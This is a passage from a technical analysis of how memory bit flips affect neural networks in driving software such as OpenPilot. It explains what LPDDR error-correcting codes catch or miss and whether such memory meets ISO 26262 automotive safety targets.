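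Researchers therefore test a random sample of flips. With 1,000 flips, they can estimate the share that are harmful to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence, but the estimate doesn't identify which bits are harmful. Even if none of the 1,000 flips does any damage, up to about 0.3% of all flips could still be harmful, or about 560,000 bits in OpenPilot.

How much this matters depends on what the sample is for. If faults strike at random, the sample gives a fair estimate of the average risk, because a kind of bit that is too rare to appear in it is also unlikely to fail in any one car. The sample is less useful for showing that the risk is very low. An upper limit of 0.3% may be too loose for the strictest safety targets, and tightening it to 0.003% would take 100,000 flawless runs.

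A sample can also miss dormant faults. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, by Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, gives an example from Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives a simulated car. Its network marks five points for the car to follow, and has separate final branches for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane. A fault in the left-turn branch moved one of the points, and the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall. A test without a left turn would not have revealed the fault.

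### Results on detectors and driving models

In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) corrupted only the weights of a network that finds vehicles, lane lines and the drivable part of the road at once. The lane lines suffered most, while the confidence scores of detected objects were less affected. The corruption typically distorted the shapes in the output rather than making detections suddenly vanish. Corrupting a whole row of weights did much more damage than corrupting a single weight. However, Munir mainly added random noise to the weights and used bit flips as a secondary method. Moderate noise can't reproduce the jump to 10³⁷, so these results are closer to what one would expect from flips in INT8 weights or in mantissa bits.

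For driving systems, Schmedding and colleagues compared random flips with flips in the weights that matter most. They used a score that other researchers had developed for deciding which weights to delete:

importance = (g × w)²

The gradient g is the rate at which the network's error changes as a weight w changes. The product g × w estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. Two bits in one 32-bit weight were then flipped, and the corrupted network drove a car in a simulator. A run counted as hazardous if the car followed another too closely or clearly left its lane.

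| System | No fault | 1,000 random weights | 500 most important weights | 50 most important weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | 0% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Learning by Cheating | 0% | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |

Most random double flips did no visible harm, even when the weights were not repaired, and the harmful ones clustered in weights that developers can identify in advance. The highest-ranked weights were mostly in the early layers, where an error can spread through more of the network.

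The position of the flip mattered more than the number of flips. In Learning by Cheating, one flipped exponent bit caused more hazards than two or three flips at random positions in the weight, and one flipped mantissa bit caused the fewest. This is expected, since two or three random flips in a 32-bit weight usually miss the highest exponent bit.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the most harmful bit flips. Starting from OpenPilot's 100 most important weights, they flipped candidate bits while the network processed recorded driving footage, kept the flip that pushed the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, and repeated the search for a second flip. Almost all the flips they found were in exponent and sign bits. When they made two such flips at a random moment, the simulated car followed too closely in 31% of runs and left its lane in 68%. When they timed the flips for a risky situation,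 the figures rose to 42% and 76%. Two random flips gave 0.5% and 1%, and fault-free runs gave 0% and 1%.

The gap between searched and random flips arises partly because the random flips changed only sign bits, and a sign flip can't change a weight by more than twice its size. Schmedding and colleagues let random flips fall anywhere in the weight and found more hazards, so the 2.6% in their table is a better guide to random faults in OpenPilot. The searched flips show how bad two wrong bits can be, but give little indication of how often a random fault would be that bad. The search also doesn't require both flips to be in the same memory word, and an ordinary error-correcting code would repair them if they were in separate words.

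Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a new network design and FP16 weights. Two flips found by the search made the car follow too closely in 35% of runs and leave the lane in 50%, while fault-free runs had no hazards. A single flip can multiply an FP16 weight by at most 65,536, far less than the 10³⁸ possible in the older format, but this was still enough to make the car accelerate towards the vehicle ahead.

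## Which memory errors does ECC correct, detect and miss?

SEC-DED, the usual code in a memory controller, does not guarantee correction or detection if three or more bits in a word are wrong. The decoder may then report the error, miss it, or flip a bit that was correct. How often each happens depends on how many check bits the code has and what the designer uses them for.

### A code small enough to work by hand

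A Hamming code adds check bits to the data, and each check bit records whether a fixed group of data bits contains an odd number of 1s. The smallest useful example has four data bits, d1 to d4, and three check bits. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (Patel, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain its tests of LPDDR4 chips.

- p1 is 1 if d1, d2 and d3 contain an odd number of 1s.
- p2 does the same for d1, d2 and d4.
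- p3 does the same for d1, d3 and d4.

For the data 1011, p1 and p2 are 0 and p3 is 1. The memory stores all seven bits, 1011 001, as one codeword.

On a read, the decoder calculates the check bits again from the data it received and compares them with the stored ones. It notes a 1 for each check that disagrees and a 0 for each that agrees, and the resulting three digits are the syndrome. Suppose d3 has flipped, so that the memory returns 1001 001. Checks p1 and p3 now disagree while p2 agrees, which gives the syndrome 101. Only d3 takes part in exactly those two checks, so the decoder flips d3 back. Each of the seven bits has a syndrome of its own:

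| Wrong bit | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndrome | 111 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 |

The syndrome depends only on which bits flipped. If two bits flip, their syndromes add digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. Flips in d3 and d4 produce 101 + 011 = 110, which is the syndrome of d2. The decoder therefore flips d2, which was correct, and passes on 1100 001. This miscorrection leaves three of the four data bits wrong, even though all three checks agree.

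The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ. The original codeword 1011 001 and the wrong result 1100 001 are at distance three, the minimum between any two codewords of this code. After one flip, a word is at distance one from its original codeword and at least two from every other, so the decoder restores the right one. After two flips, the word can be closer to a wrong codeword. In this small code, that happens with every double error, because each of the seven non-zero syndromes is already assigned to a single-bit error.

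Some errors produce a syndrome of zero, so the decoder doesn't detect them. For example, if d2, d3 and d4 flip together, their syndromes add up to 000.

### Reporting double errors and repairing whole symbols

The small code is a SEC (single error correction) code. Adding a fourth check bit over the whole word raises the minimum distance to four and makes the code SEC-DED (single error correction, double error detection). One flip makes the total number of 1s in the word odd. Two flips leave the total even but still produce a non-zero syndrome. No single flip can cause that combination, so the decoder reports an error and leaves the data unchanged. Three flips make the total odd again, so the decoder can mistake them for a single flip.

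Other codes work with groups of bits, called symbols. A Reed–Solomon code with n symbols, of which k hold data, can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols, rounded down, however many bits are wrong in each. RS(34,32) with 8-bit symbols has 32 data bytes and 2 check bytes. It can correct one byte even if all eight bits are wrong, but it can't correct two wrong bits in different bytes.

Symbol codes are useful if the symbols match the parts of the memory that fail together. Kim and colleagues describe a Chipkill design from AMD in which each symbol contains eight bits from the same chip, and two additional chips hold the check symbols. A dead chip therefore corrupts only one symbol per codeword. In LPDDR, where one chip supplies the whole word, a symbol can at best match a smaller region, such as the cells that share a wordline driver.

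### From the memory array to the processor

An LPDDR4 system can apply two codes one after the other. Steiner and colleagues modelled a chip with a (136,128) SEC code, meaning 136 bits of which 128 are data, and a controller with a (72,64) SEC-DED code. They chose the on-die code because Samsung and SK Hynix have described it in publications. A stronger on-die code would need more circuitry and time than an LPDDR4 chip allows. Only detecting errors on the die would be useless because the chip cannot report them to the controller.

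The on-die code corrects every single-bit error. Its eight check bits allow 255 non-zero syndromes; 136 of these each identify an error in one bit, and the other 119 are unused. If a double error produces an unused syndrome, the decoder changes nothing, and the data leave the chip with two wrong bits and no warning. If it produces the syndrome of a third bit, the decoder flips that bit as well.

The likelihood of this depends on how many sets of three bits have syndromes that add up to zero. In the code that Steiner and colleagues used, there are 512 such sets. Whenever two bits of a set flip, the decoder flips the third, and each set contains three pairs. Dividing by the number of all possible pairs gives the share of double errors that become triple errors:

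3 × 512 / (136 × 135 / 2) = 1,536 / 9,180 ≈ 17%.

This may be too optimistic for a real chip, since the code comes from a paper on optimising shortened Hamming codes. *COMET*, which examines how on-die and in-controller codes work together, reports an average of more than 45% for ten randomly constructed (136,128) codes. About half would be expected by chance, because the sum of two bits' syndromes can be any of the 253 non-zero values other than those two syndromes, and 134 of these values are the syndromes of other bits.

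Carmakers can't look up which figure applies to their chips, because manufacturers keep the codes secret. Patel and colleagues worked out the codes by testing LPDDR4 chips. They wrote patterns that charged only certain cells, then stopped refreshing the chips for minutes at a time so that cells lost their charge. An error in any other data cell had to be a miscorrection, and enough of these errors revealed the whole code. Among 80 chips from three manufacturers, chips of the same model appeared to share a code, and different manufacturers appeared to use different codes. The researchers could not check their results against the real designs, and could not publish the codes for confidentiality reasons.

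After correction, the chip drops its eight check bits. In the model, the controller then uses only 72 of the remaining 128 bits, 64 for data and eight for its own check bits. Steiner and colleagues chose this layout to keep the calculation simple, although it wastes half the memory's capacity. Wrong bits in the unused part do no harm. If three wrong bits are spread at random over the original 136, none of them is among the dropped check bits in 83% of cases. In 17.5% of those cases, all three are within the controller's 72 bits.

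The controller's code repairs the word if one wrong bit is left and reports an error if two are left. If three are left, Steiner and colleagues assume a 56% chance of miscorrection for the Hsiao code, a popular form of SEC-DED that needs relatively little hardware. A simple count gives the same number. In a Hsiao code, every single-bit error has a syndrome with an odd number of 1s, and so does every triple error, because its syndrome is the sum of three such syndromes. Eight check bits allow 128 odd syndromes, and 72 of them match single-bit errors. If triple errors spread evenly over the 128, the decoder treats 72/128 = 56% of them as single-bit errors and miscorrects them. Steiner and colleagues cite other codes that lower the figure to about 48% but may need more complex hardware.

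Multiplying the steps gives the share of random double errors in the array that end as silent corruption:

17% × 83% × 17.5% × 56% ≈ 1.4%.

Using the figures for random codes from *COMET*, the rate of silent corruption is about 3.6%. The rate is higher when the two flipped bits are adjacent, because they usually end up in the same 72-bit controller word. If both are certain to be in that word, even the optimised on-die code leads to silent corruption in about 5% of cases.

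Without the on-die code, the controller would have caught all of these double errors. *COMET* therefore correctly concludes that on-die ECC makes memory less reliable when double errors occur. But the on-die code also continually corrects single wrong bits, so a later error in the same word is usually the only one there, and it hides weak cells that a manufacturer would otherwise have to reject.

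*COMET* also estimates one silent corruption per 300,000 decoded words at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the steps for that rate gives nearly the same result. Kim and colleagues quote one per 3 million accesses for what looks like the same finding, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. Neither can be used to predict what happens in a car, because at 10⁻⁴ OpenPilot's convolution weights would contain about 18,600 wrong bits.

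A miscorrection can also corrupt a weight that the original fault did not affect. The controller's 72-bit word holds four bfloat16 weights, so four of its bits are highest exponent bits. If miscorrections flipped bits at random, about one in 18 would turn a small, correct weight into an enormous one.

Criss and colleagues describe changes to DDR5's on-die ECC that limit this kind of damage by containing miscorrections after multi-bit errors. The designers arrange the syndromes so that errors within one region, typically 16 bits from one data pin, never add up to the syndrome of a bit outside it. A symbol code in the controller then still has only one bad symbol to correct. *Unraveling codes* (2024) adds that a failure of part of a row in DDR5 affects only one or two data lines. LPDDR6, the successor to the memory in today's cars, has no such rule for its syndromes, according to Kim and colleagues.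 Its on-die code is SEC-DED, so it does not try to correct double errors, but it can still turn three wrong bits into four.

### What share of larger errors does a code catch?

Buch derived two formulas for the diagnostic coverage of multi-bit errors. They assume that a fault replaces the whole word with a random one.

A code with d data bits and e check bits has 2^(d+e) possible words, of which 2^d are valid codewords. If the decoder only detects errors, it misses an error exactly when the random word happens to be valid:

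coverage when only detecting = 1 − 2^d / 2^(d+e) = 1 − 2^(−e).

The number of data bits cancels out. If the decoder also corrects single-bit errors, it accepts many more words. Each codeword has d + e neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and the decoder changes each of these neighbours into that codeword. So for every valid codeword, there are d + e + 1 words that lead to a confident answer:

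coverage when also correcting one bit = 1 − (d + e + 1) × 2^(−e).

| Code | Check bits | Only detecting | Also correcting one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,4), the example above | 3 | 87.5% | 0% |
| (39,32) | 7 | 99.2% | 68.75% |
| (72,64) | 8 | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| (272,256) | 16 | 99.998% | 99.58% |

The 0% for the small code agrees with the worked example, in which every word is either valid or one flip from a valid word. (For the (39,32) code, Buch gives 99.6% when only detecting, but his formula yields 99.2% with seven check bits.)

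Buch says memory controllers often use the (72,64) code for inline ECC. This code misses one random word in 256 when it only detects errors, and 73 in 256 (28.5%) when it also corrects them. The hardware and the stored check bits are the same in both cases. A decoder that only detects errors stops once it finds a non-zero syndrome, before it works out which bit to flip.

### Are all error patterns equally likely?

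Real faults don't replace every word with a random one, and 71.5% is an average of two very different cases. Buch simulated errors by the number of wrong bits and found that the codes catch nearly all errors with an even number and miss many with an odd number. The syndromes of the (72,64) Hsiao code show why:

- **An even number of wrong bits** gives one of the 128 even syndromes. Only 000...0 counts as "no error", so the decoder misses about 1/128, or 0.8%.
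- **An odd number of wrong bits** gives one of the 128 odd syndromes. The decoder mistakes 72 of them for a single-bit error, so it misses about 56%.

The 28.5% in the formula is the average of 0.8% and 56%. But ECC detects all errors from a fault that always flips two bits, and only about 44% of those from a fault that always flips three. Reaching even 44% requires a decoder that reports unused odd syndromes, and Buch warns that a simple textbook design might lack this logic. Steiner and colleagues assumed that the controller detects only half of the larger multi-bit errors.

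The formula works well for faults that scramble many bits, even adjacent ones. Kim and colleagues simulated LPDDR6 failures in which each of 32 neighbouring bits flipped with a probability of one half. With SEC-DED and 16 check bits for 256 data bits, 0.412% of the errors were silent, compared with 0.417% from the formula. When the failure affected 16 neighbouring bits, 0.389% were silent.

The 71.5% figure is less accurate for faults that affect only a few bits of a word. Suppose a data pin that supplies four bits of each 72-bit word is stuck at 0. If each bit should be 1 half the time, a word can have zero to four wrong bits, and a quarter of all words have three. The decoder then detects about 80% of the words with at least two errors. An engineer who knows which pins supply which bits can calculate this percentage for each type of fault, which would be more reliable than using 71.5% for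 all of them.

The formula also describes a single word, but a broken circuit can affect thousands. If a failed wordline driver scrambles part of every word in its row, the controller has another chance to detect the fault each time it reads a word. The chance that four consecutive scrambled words all pass without a report is 0.285⁴, or less than 1%. Accelerators reread the weights at least once every few images, so a report should come quickly, though it helps only if the system reacts to it. Steiner and colleagues count only one chance of detection per fault, so their estimate is pessimistic for faults of this kind.

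ECC doesn't get these repeated chances to detect a multi-bit soft error in a single stored word. The same bits are wrong at every read and produce the same syndrome, so if ECC misses the error once, it keeps missing it until the computer reloads the weights.

### Errors that look like valid data

Some faults return a valid codeword every time, and no number of further chances helps the decoder to find them.

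One such fault delivers only zeros. In every linear code, including those described here, the check bits are all 0 when the data bits are all 0, so the all-zero word is valid. Practically all memory codes are linear. If an LPDDR4 chip fails to drive the data bus, electrical termination pulls all the pins to 0, and the controller receives a word that passes every check. In the model of Steiner and colleagues, this fault passes through the SEC-DED stage undetected. A single zero weight is usually harmless, but a chip that keeps returning zeros can set whole layers to zero.

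The controller can avoid this problem by inverting two check bits before it writes a word and inverting the same two back after each read. An all-zero word then has two mismatched check bits, which the decoder reports as a double error. Inverting only one bit would not be enough, because SEC-DED would treat the mismatch as a single-bit error and "correct" it.

ECC also misses addressing errors, because the memory returns the wrong row together with check bits that match it. Coverage of these errors is therefore zero, regardless of the number of check bits. In the model by Steiner and colleagues, this fault bypasses both codes and goes directly to the output.

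To detect that a word came from the wrong location, the controller has to include the address in the check-bit calculation. On a write, it calculates the check bits from the data and the address, but stores only the data and the check bits. On a read, it repeats the calculation with the returned data and the requested address. If the chip returns a word from another location, the requested address doesn't match the one used to calculate the stored check bits, so the decoder computes a non-zero syndrome, as if address bits had flipped.

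Including the address in the check-bit calculation catches address errors only as well as the code detects errors in general. If the wrong address differs from the intended one in several bits, the syndrome can match that of a single-bit data error. The decoder then flips that data bit and accepts the wrong word. If the syndromes are effectively random, a code with eight check bits and 64 data bits misses about 28.5% of such errors, and one with 16 check bits and 256 data bits misses about 0.4%. A write that never took place also goes undetected, because the old word is still at the correct address with matching check bits.

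The placement of the check bits also affects whether ECC detects addressing errors. In the simplified layout of Steiner and colleagues, data and inline check bits come from the same row. They mention that a controller could spread a codeword over several banks or read operations to save space. This would also help detect addressing errors, because a decoder fault in one bank would return data that don't match the check bits from another.

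### Correcting less in order to detect more

A code has a fixed number of syndromes, and each one that the designer uses for correction is no longer available for detection. GPU memory illustrates this. It has 16 check bits for 256 data bits, which allows 65,536 syndromes, and Ko and colleagues compare two ways of using them:

| Code | Repairs | Syndromes used for repairs | Detects of the larger errors |
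|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED | any one bit | 272 | about 99.6% |
| RS(34,32) | any one byte | 8,670 | about 86.8% |

Each of the 34 bytes can be wrong in 255 ways, which gives the 8,670 syndromes. The symbol code repairs more faults than SEC-DED, but when a fault is too large for it, silent corruption is about 32 times as likely as with SEC-DED. Ko and colleagues report that manufacturers often prefer SEC-DED for this reason. When SEC-DED detects an error it can't repair, a data centre can return to a saved state and repeat the work.

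Steiner and colleagues argue that detecting errors matters more than correcting them in a car, because a car can't repeat the last half second of driving but can often enter a safe state. They recommend codes such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is commonly used for pure detection. However, most DRAM faults affect a single bit, and with detection alone, each of these would become an uncorrectable error that might force the car to stop.

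Buch proposes two ways to get both. One is to put detection on top of correction. The chip repairs single-bit errors in its array, a separate code can protect the bus, and the controller uses its own check bits only to detect whatever is left. Kim and colleagues simulated a system of this kind for LPDDR6 and compared it with one that also uses SEC-DED in the controller:

| Fault | SEC-DED in the controller | CRC in the controller |
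|---|---|---|
| One wrong bit in the array | always corrected | always corrected |
| 16 neighbouring bits scrambled | 0.389% silent | 0.000% silent |
| 32 neighbouring bits scrambled | 0.412% silent | 0.001% silent |
| One wrong bit between array and controller | always corrected | always reported, never corrected |

Replacing SEC-DED with a CRC reduces silent errors from large faults by a factor of several hundred without using more memory, but the system can no longer correct single-bit errors that arise after on-die correction. A second read may return the correct data if the disturbance was brief, but a permanent defect in the interface would keep causing uncorrectable errors. The computer may also be able to reload a clean copy of the weights from flash.

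Buch's other proposal is to keep SEC-DED but use more check bits than it needs, which he calls overprovisioning. For 256 data bits, SEC-DED needs only ten check bits, but by his formula such a code would miss 26% of random multi-bit errors. Each additional check bit roughly halves that share, which falls to 0.42% with 16 check bits.

The overprovisioned (272,256) code takes up less memory than the common (72,64) code. It protects 256 bits with 16 check bits, whereas four (72,64) words use 32, and it misses a much smaller share of large errors. However, it can correct only one wrong bit in each group of 256, instead of one in each group of 64. Changing a few bytes is also less convenient, because the computer must read the whole word, alter it and recalculate all the check bits. This hardly matters for a network's weights, which the computer writes once at start-up and then only reads.

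In *Cerberus*, Kim and colleagues propose that the chip, the bus and the controller share one set of check bits instead of each having its own. With the same 32 check bits per 256 data bits as LPDDR6, their code corrected every 16-bit error cluster in the simulations and every pair of separate wrong bits. When 32 neighbouring bits were scrambled, 0.026% of the errors remained silent, a smaller share than with SEC-DED on LPDDR6 but a larger one than with the CRC. Memory and processor manufacturers would have to agree on a common code before anyone could build this design. The code would also need separate protection against all-zero words, because it is linear, and against accesses to the wrong row, because it calculates its check bits from the data alone.

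## Does ECC-protected memory meet automotive safety targets?

Standard LPDDR4 with the usual error-correcting codes probably misses the ISO 26262 targets, even those for ASIL B. A stronger code in the memory controller could close most of the gap, and Micron now sells memory for ASIL D systems. But outsiders can't easily check whether a particular car meets the targets, because memory manufacturers don't publish the necessary failure rates.

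### The metrics and their targets

ISO 26262 distinguishes systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or manufacturing, from random hardware faults. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) illustrates a systematic fault with a car whose specification calls for square wheels. Careful development can prevent systematic faults, but all hardware eventually fails, so the standard sets numerical targets for random failures.

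The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of faults that can't cause the hazard on their own:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of faults that can cause the hazard on their own) / (rate of all faults in safety-related hardware).

Faults that no safety mechanism covers count against this metric, as do covered faults that the mechanism misses. If ECC detects half of a memory's multi-bit errors, the undetected half counts.

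The latent fault metric (LFM) concerns faults that do no harm until a second fault occurs. If the circuit that reports ECC errors breaks, for example, the car still drives normally because the data are correct, but the next uncorrectable error will go unreported.

LFM = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults except those that count against the SPFM).

A fault is not latent if a self-test finds it or the driver notices it in time.

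The residual failure rate is formally called the "probabilistic metric for random hardware failures" (PMHF). The chipmaker Renesas describes it as the average probability of failure per hour over the system's operational lifetime. Unlike a raw failure rate, it excludes failures that the safety mechanisms catch.

| | SPFM | LFM | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT |
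| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT |

Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* gives the values in the table for the 2018 edition of the standard, which is still current. ISO (2018) lists "updated target values for hardware architecture metrics" among the changes from the 2011 edition, but these values match those that Steiner and colleagues took from the 2011 edition. The targets could still change, since ISO (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot on a draft successor.

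The targets are also flexible in some ways. Infineon describes the published values as one possible source for a system's targets, and adds that engineers can evaluate each cause of a hazard separately instead of calculating the PMHF. An In Compliance Magazine article on the first edition of ISO 26262 lists the PMHF target as a requirement for ASIL C and D but only a recommendation for ASIL B.

All three metrics apply to a whole system, such as a control unit. Micron points out that the two percentages apply unchanged to the memory, but the memory shares the FIT budget with every other component. Micron expects the DRAM to get a low single-digit percentage of that budget. At 4%, the memory can contribute up to 4 FIT at ASIL B or C and 0.4 FIT at ASIL D.

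### A fault tree for LPDDR4

In 2021, Steiner and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz, TU Kaiserslautern and a Fraunhofer institute calculated these metrics for an example system. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace how basic faults combine into a failure. Each part of the memory had its own tree, and the errors leaving one part were the input to the next.

The example has two LPDDR4 chips, which the model divides into eight identical half channels. Each half channel stores 4 Gib of data and 0.25 Gib of on-die check bits (1 Gib is 1,024 Mib, or about a billion bits). Steiner and colleagues took a rate of 0.066 FIT per Mib from earlier research:

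4.25 × 1,024 Mib × 0.066 FIT per Mib ≈ 287 FIT per half channel.

All eight together have about 2,298 FIT. The rest of the control unit is assumed to have 1,920 FIT, half of which is safety-related, with safety mechanisms that catch 90% of that half. This leaves 96 FIT uncaught. ASIL B and C allow 100 FIT in total, so the memory can contribute at most 4 FIT.

Earlier research also suggested that about 70% of the faults are single-bit. There were no measurements of how the other 30% divides, so Steiner and colleagues tried three scenarios:

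| Type of error | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bit | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Double-bit | 7.48% | 20% | 6% |
| Larger multi-bit | 7.48% | 6% | 20% |
| All-zero read | 7.48% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Bus disturbance | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong data (for example, from another row) | 7.48% | 2% | 2% |

The data pass through single-bit correction on the chip and then through SEC-DED in the controller. Even with both codes, the control unit doesn't reach ASIL B in any scenario.

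The study gives only the totals, but its inputs are enough to work out by arithmetic which errors are left. For scenario 1:

- **Wrong data:** 7.48% of 2,298 FIT is 172 FIT. Neither code detects any of these errors.
- **All-zero reads:** These add another 172 FIT, also with no detection.
- **Larger multi-bit errors and bus disturbances:** Together they have 174 FIT. The model assumes that SEC-DED detects half, which leaves 87 FIT.
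- **Double-bit errors:** They start at 172 FIT, but only about 1.4% end as silent corruption, or 2 FIT.
- **The rest of the control unit:** 96 FIT.

The sum is 529 FIT, the same as in the study. This method also reproduces the totals for the other two scenarios.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 172 FIT | 46 FIT | 46 FIT |
| All-zero reads | 172 FIT | 44 FIT | 44 FIT |
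| Undetected multi-bit errors and bus disturbances | 87 FIT | 70 FIT | 231 FIT |
| Double-bit errors | 2 FIT | 6 FIT | 2 FIT |
| Rest of the control unit | 96 FIT | 96 FIT | 96 FIT |
| **Total** | **529 FIT** | **262 FIT** | **419 FIT** |
| SPFM in the study | 87.5% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| LFM in the study | 94.3% | 89.9% | 91.3% |

In scenario 1, wrong data and all-zero reads account for about four fifths of the failure rate that remains after error correction. In scenario 3, most of the remaining failure rate comes from multi-bit errors. The 231 FIT figure is probably too high, because in the model the controller has only one chance to detect each fault. But even if the controller caught every multi-bit error, the memory would still have a failure rate of about 92 FIT, compared with a budget of 4 FIT.

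Scenarios 2 and 3 pass the SPFM target for ASIL B. However, the study's percentages include the rest of the control unit, whose SPFM is 95% on the assumed numbers. For the memory alone, the same inputs give 81%, 93% and 86% for the three scenarios, so only scenario 2 would pass. Steiner and colleagues write that all three scenarios reach the ASIL D level for the latent fault metric, although scenario 2 is just short of it at 89.9%.

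### How much depends on the assumptions?

DRAM manufacturers don't disclose their error rates, so Steiner and colleagues had to assume many of their inputs. These include the three scenarios, the share of multi-bit errors that the controller detects, the failure rate of the correction circuits (0.1 FIT each) and all the figures for the rest of the control unit.

The overall failure rate of 0.066 FIT per Mib may be much too high. It gives each of the two chips about 1,150 FIT, while Beigi and colleagues found 72 to 96 FIT per chip in DDR4 servers. The server chips may hold less data, which would explain part of the difference. With the server rates, the memory's residual failure rate would be 10 to 36 FIT, depending on the scenario, instead of 166 to 433. The control unit would then have 106 to 132 FIT and narrowly miss the ASIL B target, which a designer could meet by improving other components.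 The unit would still miss the ASIL D target, because the memory alone would use up the 10 FIT allowed for the whole unit.

The memory's SPFM depends on how the faults divide among the error types, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. The overall fault rate doesn't affect the SPFM, because lowering it reduces the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

The fault tree also treats every reported error as safe because it assumes the car then enters a safe state. In scenario 1, the controller detects 87 FIT of multi-bit errors. Over 9,500 operating hours, these errors would force about 830 out of a million cars to switch off a driving function or stop. The remaining silent errors would affect about 4,100 out of a million cars. Many of these errors would have no visible effect on a neural network, but the fault tree does not account for that.

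### Does Micron's analysis confirm the result?

Micron's white paper, last revised in 2023, also found that standard LPDDR with a (72,64) SEC-DED code in the controller is "not able to reach even the ASIL B" targets.

The fault-tree study shares important inputs with Micron's analysis, although Micron describes it as independent confirmation. Steiner and colleagues took their error types and the 4% budget share from publications about Micron's approach, and modelled their controller code on a Micron presentation. In his own paper, Buch thanks Matthias Jung, who co-wrote the fault-tree study, for technical discussions. The fault-tree study does more than repeat Micron's analysis, because it uses its own failure rate and its own model of how errors pass through the two codes. Still, if Micron's list of failure modes were wrong, both analyses could be wrong in the same way.

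Micron's commercial interest is a reason for caution here too, and the white paper doesn't give the FIT values behind its verdict.

### Would a stronger code be enough?

Judging by the fault tree's inputs, a better controller code could bring the memory within the 4 FIT budget for ASIL B and C, but not the 0.4 FIT budget for ASIL D. Suppose the controller in scenario 1 used the (272,256) code, which can correct one wrong bit and misses about 0.42% of random multi-bit errors by Buch's formula. Suppose it also included the address when computing the check bits and inverted two of those bits, so that all-zero words no longer looked valid. Wrong data and larger multi-bit errors would then fall from 346 FIT to about 1.4 FIT in total. Double-bit errors would add a few tenths, leaving the memory under 2 FIT.

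If the controller used the same 16 check bits only to detect errors and left correction to the chip, it would miss about 0.0015% of random errors. The missed errors would amount to less than 0.01 FIT, well within the ASIL D budget.

A real system would do worse than this calculation, which assumes that multi-bit errors are random with respect to the code and that the car reacts in time to each one the controller reports. Faults in the correction circuits would also matter more. At 0.1 FIT each, the model's 16 circuits total 1.6 FIT, although most of their faults do harm only if another fault follows. The fault tree also has no separate entry for failed writes, which leave old data and matching check bits in the chip. The computer could catch failed writes of weights by reading the network back after loading it and comparing it with the copy in flash.

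The LPDDR4 result shows that two single-bit-correcting codes, neither of which can detect a wrong address, are poorly suited to the faults in the model, not that ECC in general is too weak for cars.

### What does an ASIL D label on a memory chip cover?

In June 2022, the assessment company exida certified Micron's LPDDR5 for ASIL D. Micron quotes exida as saying that the chips have safety features that go far beyond the industry standard.

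A newer data sheet, Micron's *x32 Automotive LPDDR5X SDRAM* (2026), states that the chip has ASIL D "systematic fault coverage", which concerns how Micron developed it. It also states that the chip is "suitable for meeting random HW metrics up to ASIL D". This second claim does not guarantee that every computer with the chip meets the targets, because that also depends on the controller's code, how the system responds to reported errors, and all the other hardware.

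The data sheet refers customers to a sales representative for the safety documents. According to the Micron white paper, these include a report on the failure analysis. A carmaker can use that report to replace the assumptions in the fault tree with figures for its own chips.

A car can also use memory without such a certificate. Micron describes three ways to justify this under ISO 26262:

- The carmaker or its supplier evaluates the chip itself, which can occupy several people for up to 12 months.
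- It shows that the chip has worked well in similar uses. For ASIL D, Micron estimates that this takes about five million chips in the field and four to six years.
- It adds a checker to the processor that can detect the memory's systematic faults.

All three deal with mistakes in the chip's design or production. The carmaker still has to meet the targets for random failures, with or without a certificate.

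Little public detail is available about memory protection in actual vehicle computers. Steiner and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Matsubara and colleagues on a processor for autonomous driving with LPDDR4 memory. The processor reaches ASIL D with the help of DRAM ECC and duplicated processor cores. The paper describes neither the error-correcting code nor the failure rates, so it doesn't show whether the processor's designers solved the problem in the memory or relied on other parts of the system.

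### Protection in LPDDR5X and LPDDR6

LPDDR5 introduced link ECC, which protects data on the bus between the chip and the controller. Micron (2023) lists it in a data sheet for automotive LPDDR5X. In the LPDDR4 fault tree, bus disturbances cause only 0.1% of the faults, so link ECC would remove about 1 of the 433 FIT that remain in scenario 1. The benefit could be larger if Buch is right that the package and the circuits around the cell array cause most multi-bit errors, since some of those errors arise on the way to the bus. But link ECC can't detect errors that occur before the chip calculates the link's check bits.

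Micron has also developed the Direct Link ECC Protocol (DLEP), which removes the slowdown caused by inline ECC. Micron claims that DLEP also helps LPDDR5X systems meet the ASIL D hardware metrics. The processor's memory controller has to support the protocol. Micron's *Advancing DLEP verification and compliance with Cadence Design Systems* describes how Cadence, which licenses circuit designs to chipmakers, is building DLEP into its controllers. Micron announced the same for Synopsys, a competitor of Cadence.

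The industry body JEDEC announced the LPDDR6 standard in July 2025. It allows more checks than LPDDR4. The table lists these checks and their likely limits, which are inferred from what each mechanism does, not from tests of LPDDR6 chips.

| Mechanism | What it can catch | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on commands and addresses | An address that changes on its way to the chip | A faulty decoder that opens the wrong row inside the chip |
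| Link protection | Bits that change on the data bus | Data that were wrong before they left the array |
| Error scrubbing | A single wrong bit, before a second one appears in the same word | Several wrong bits from one fault |
| Memory self-test | Lasting defects present during the test | Soft errors, and defects that appear after the test |

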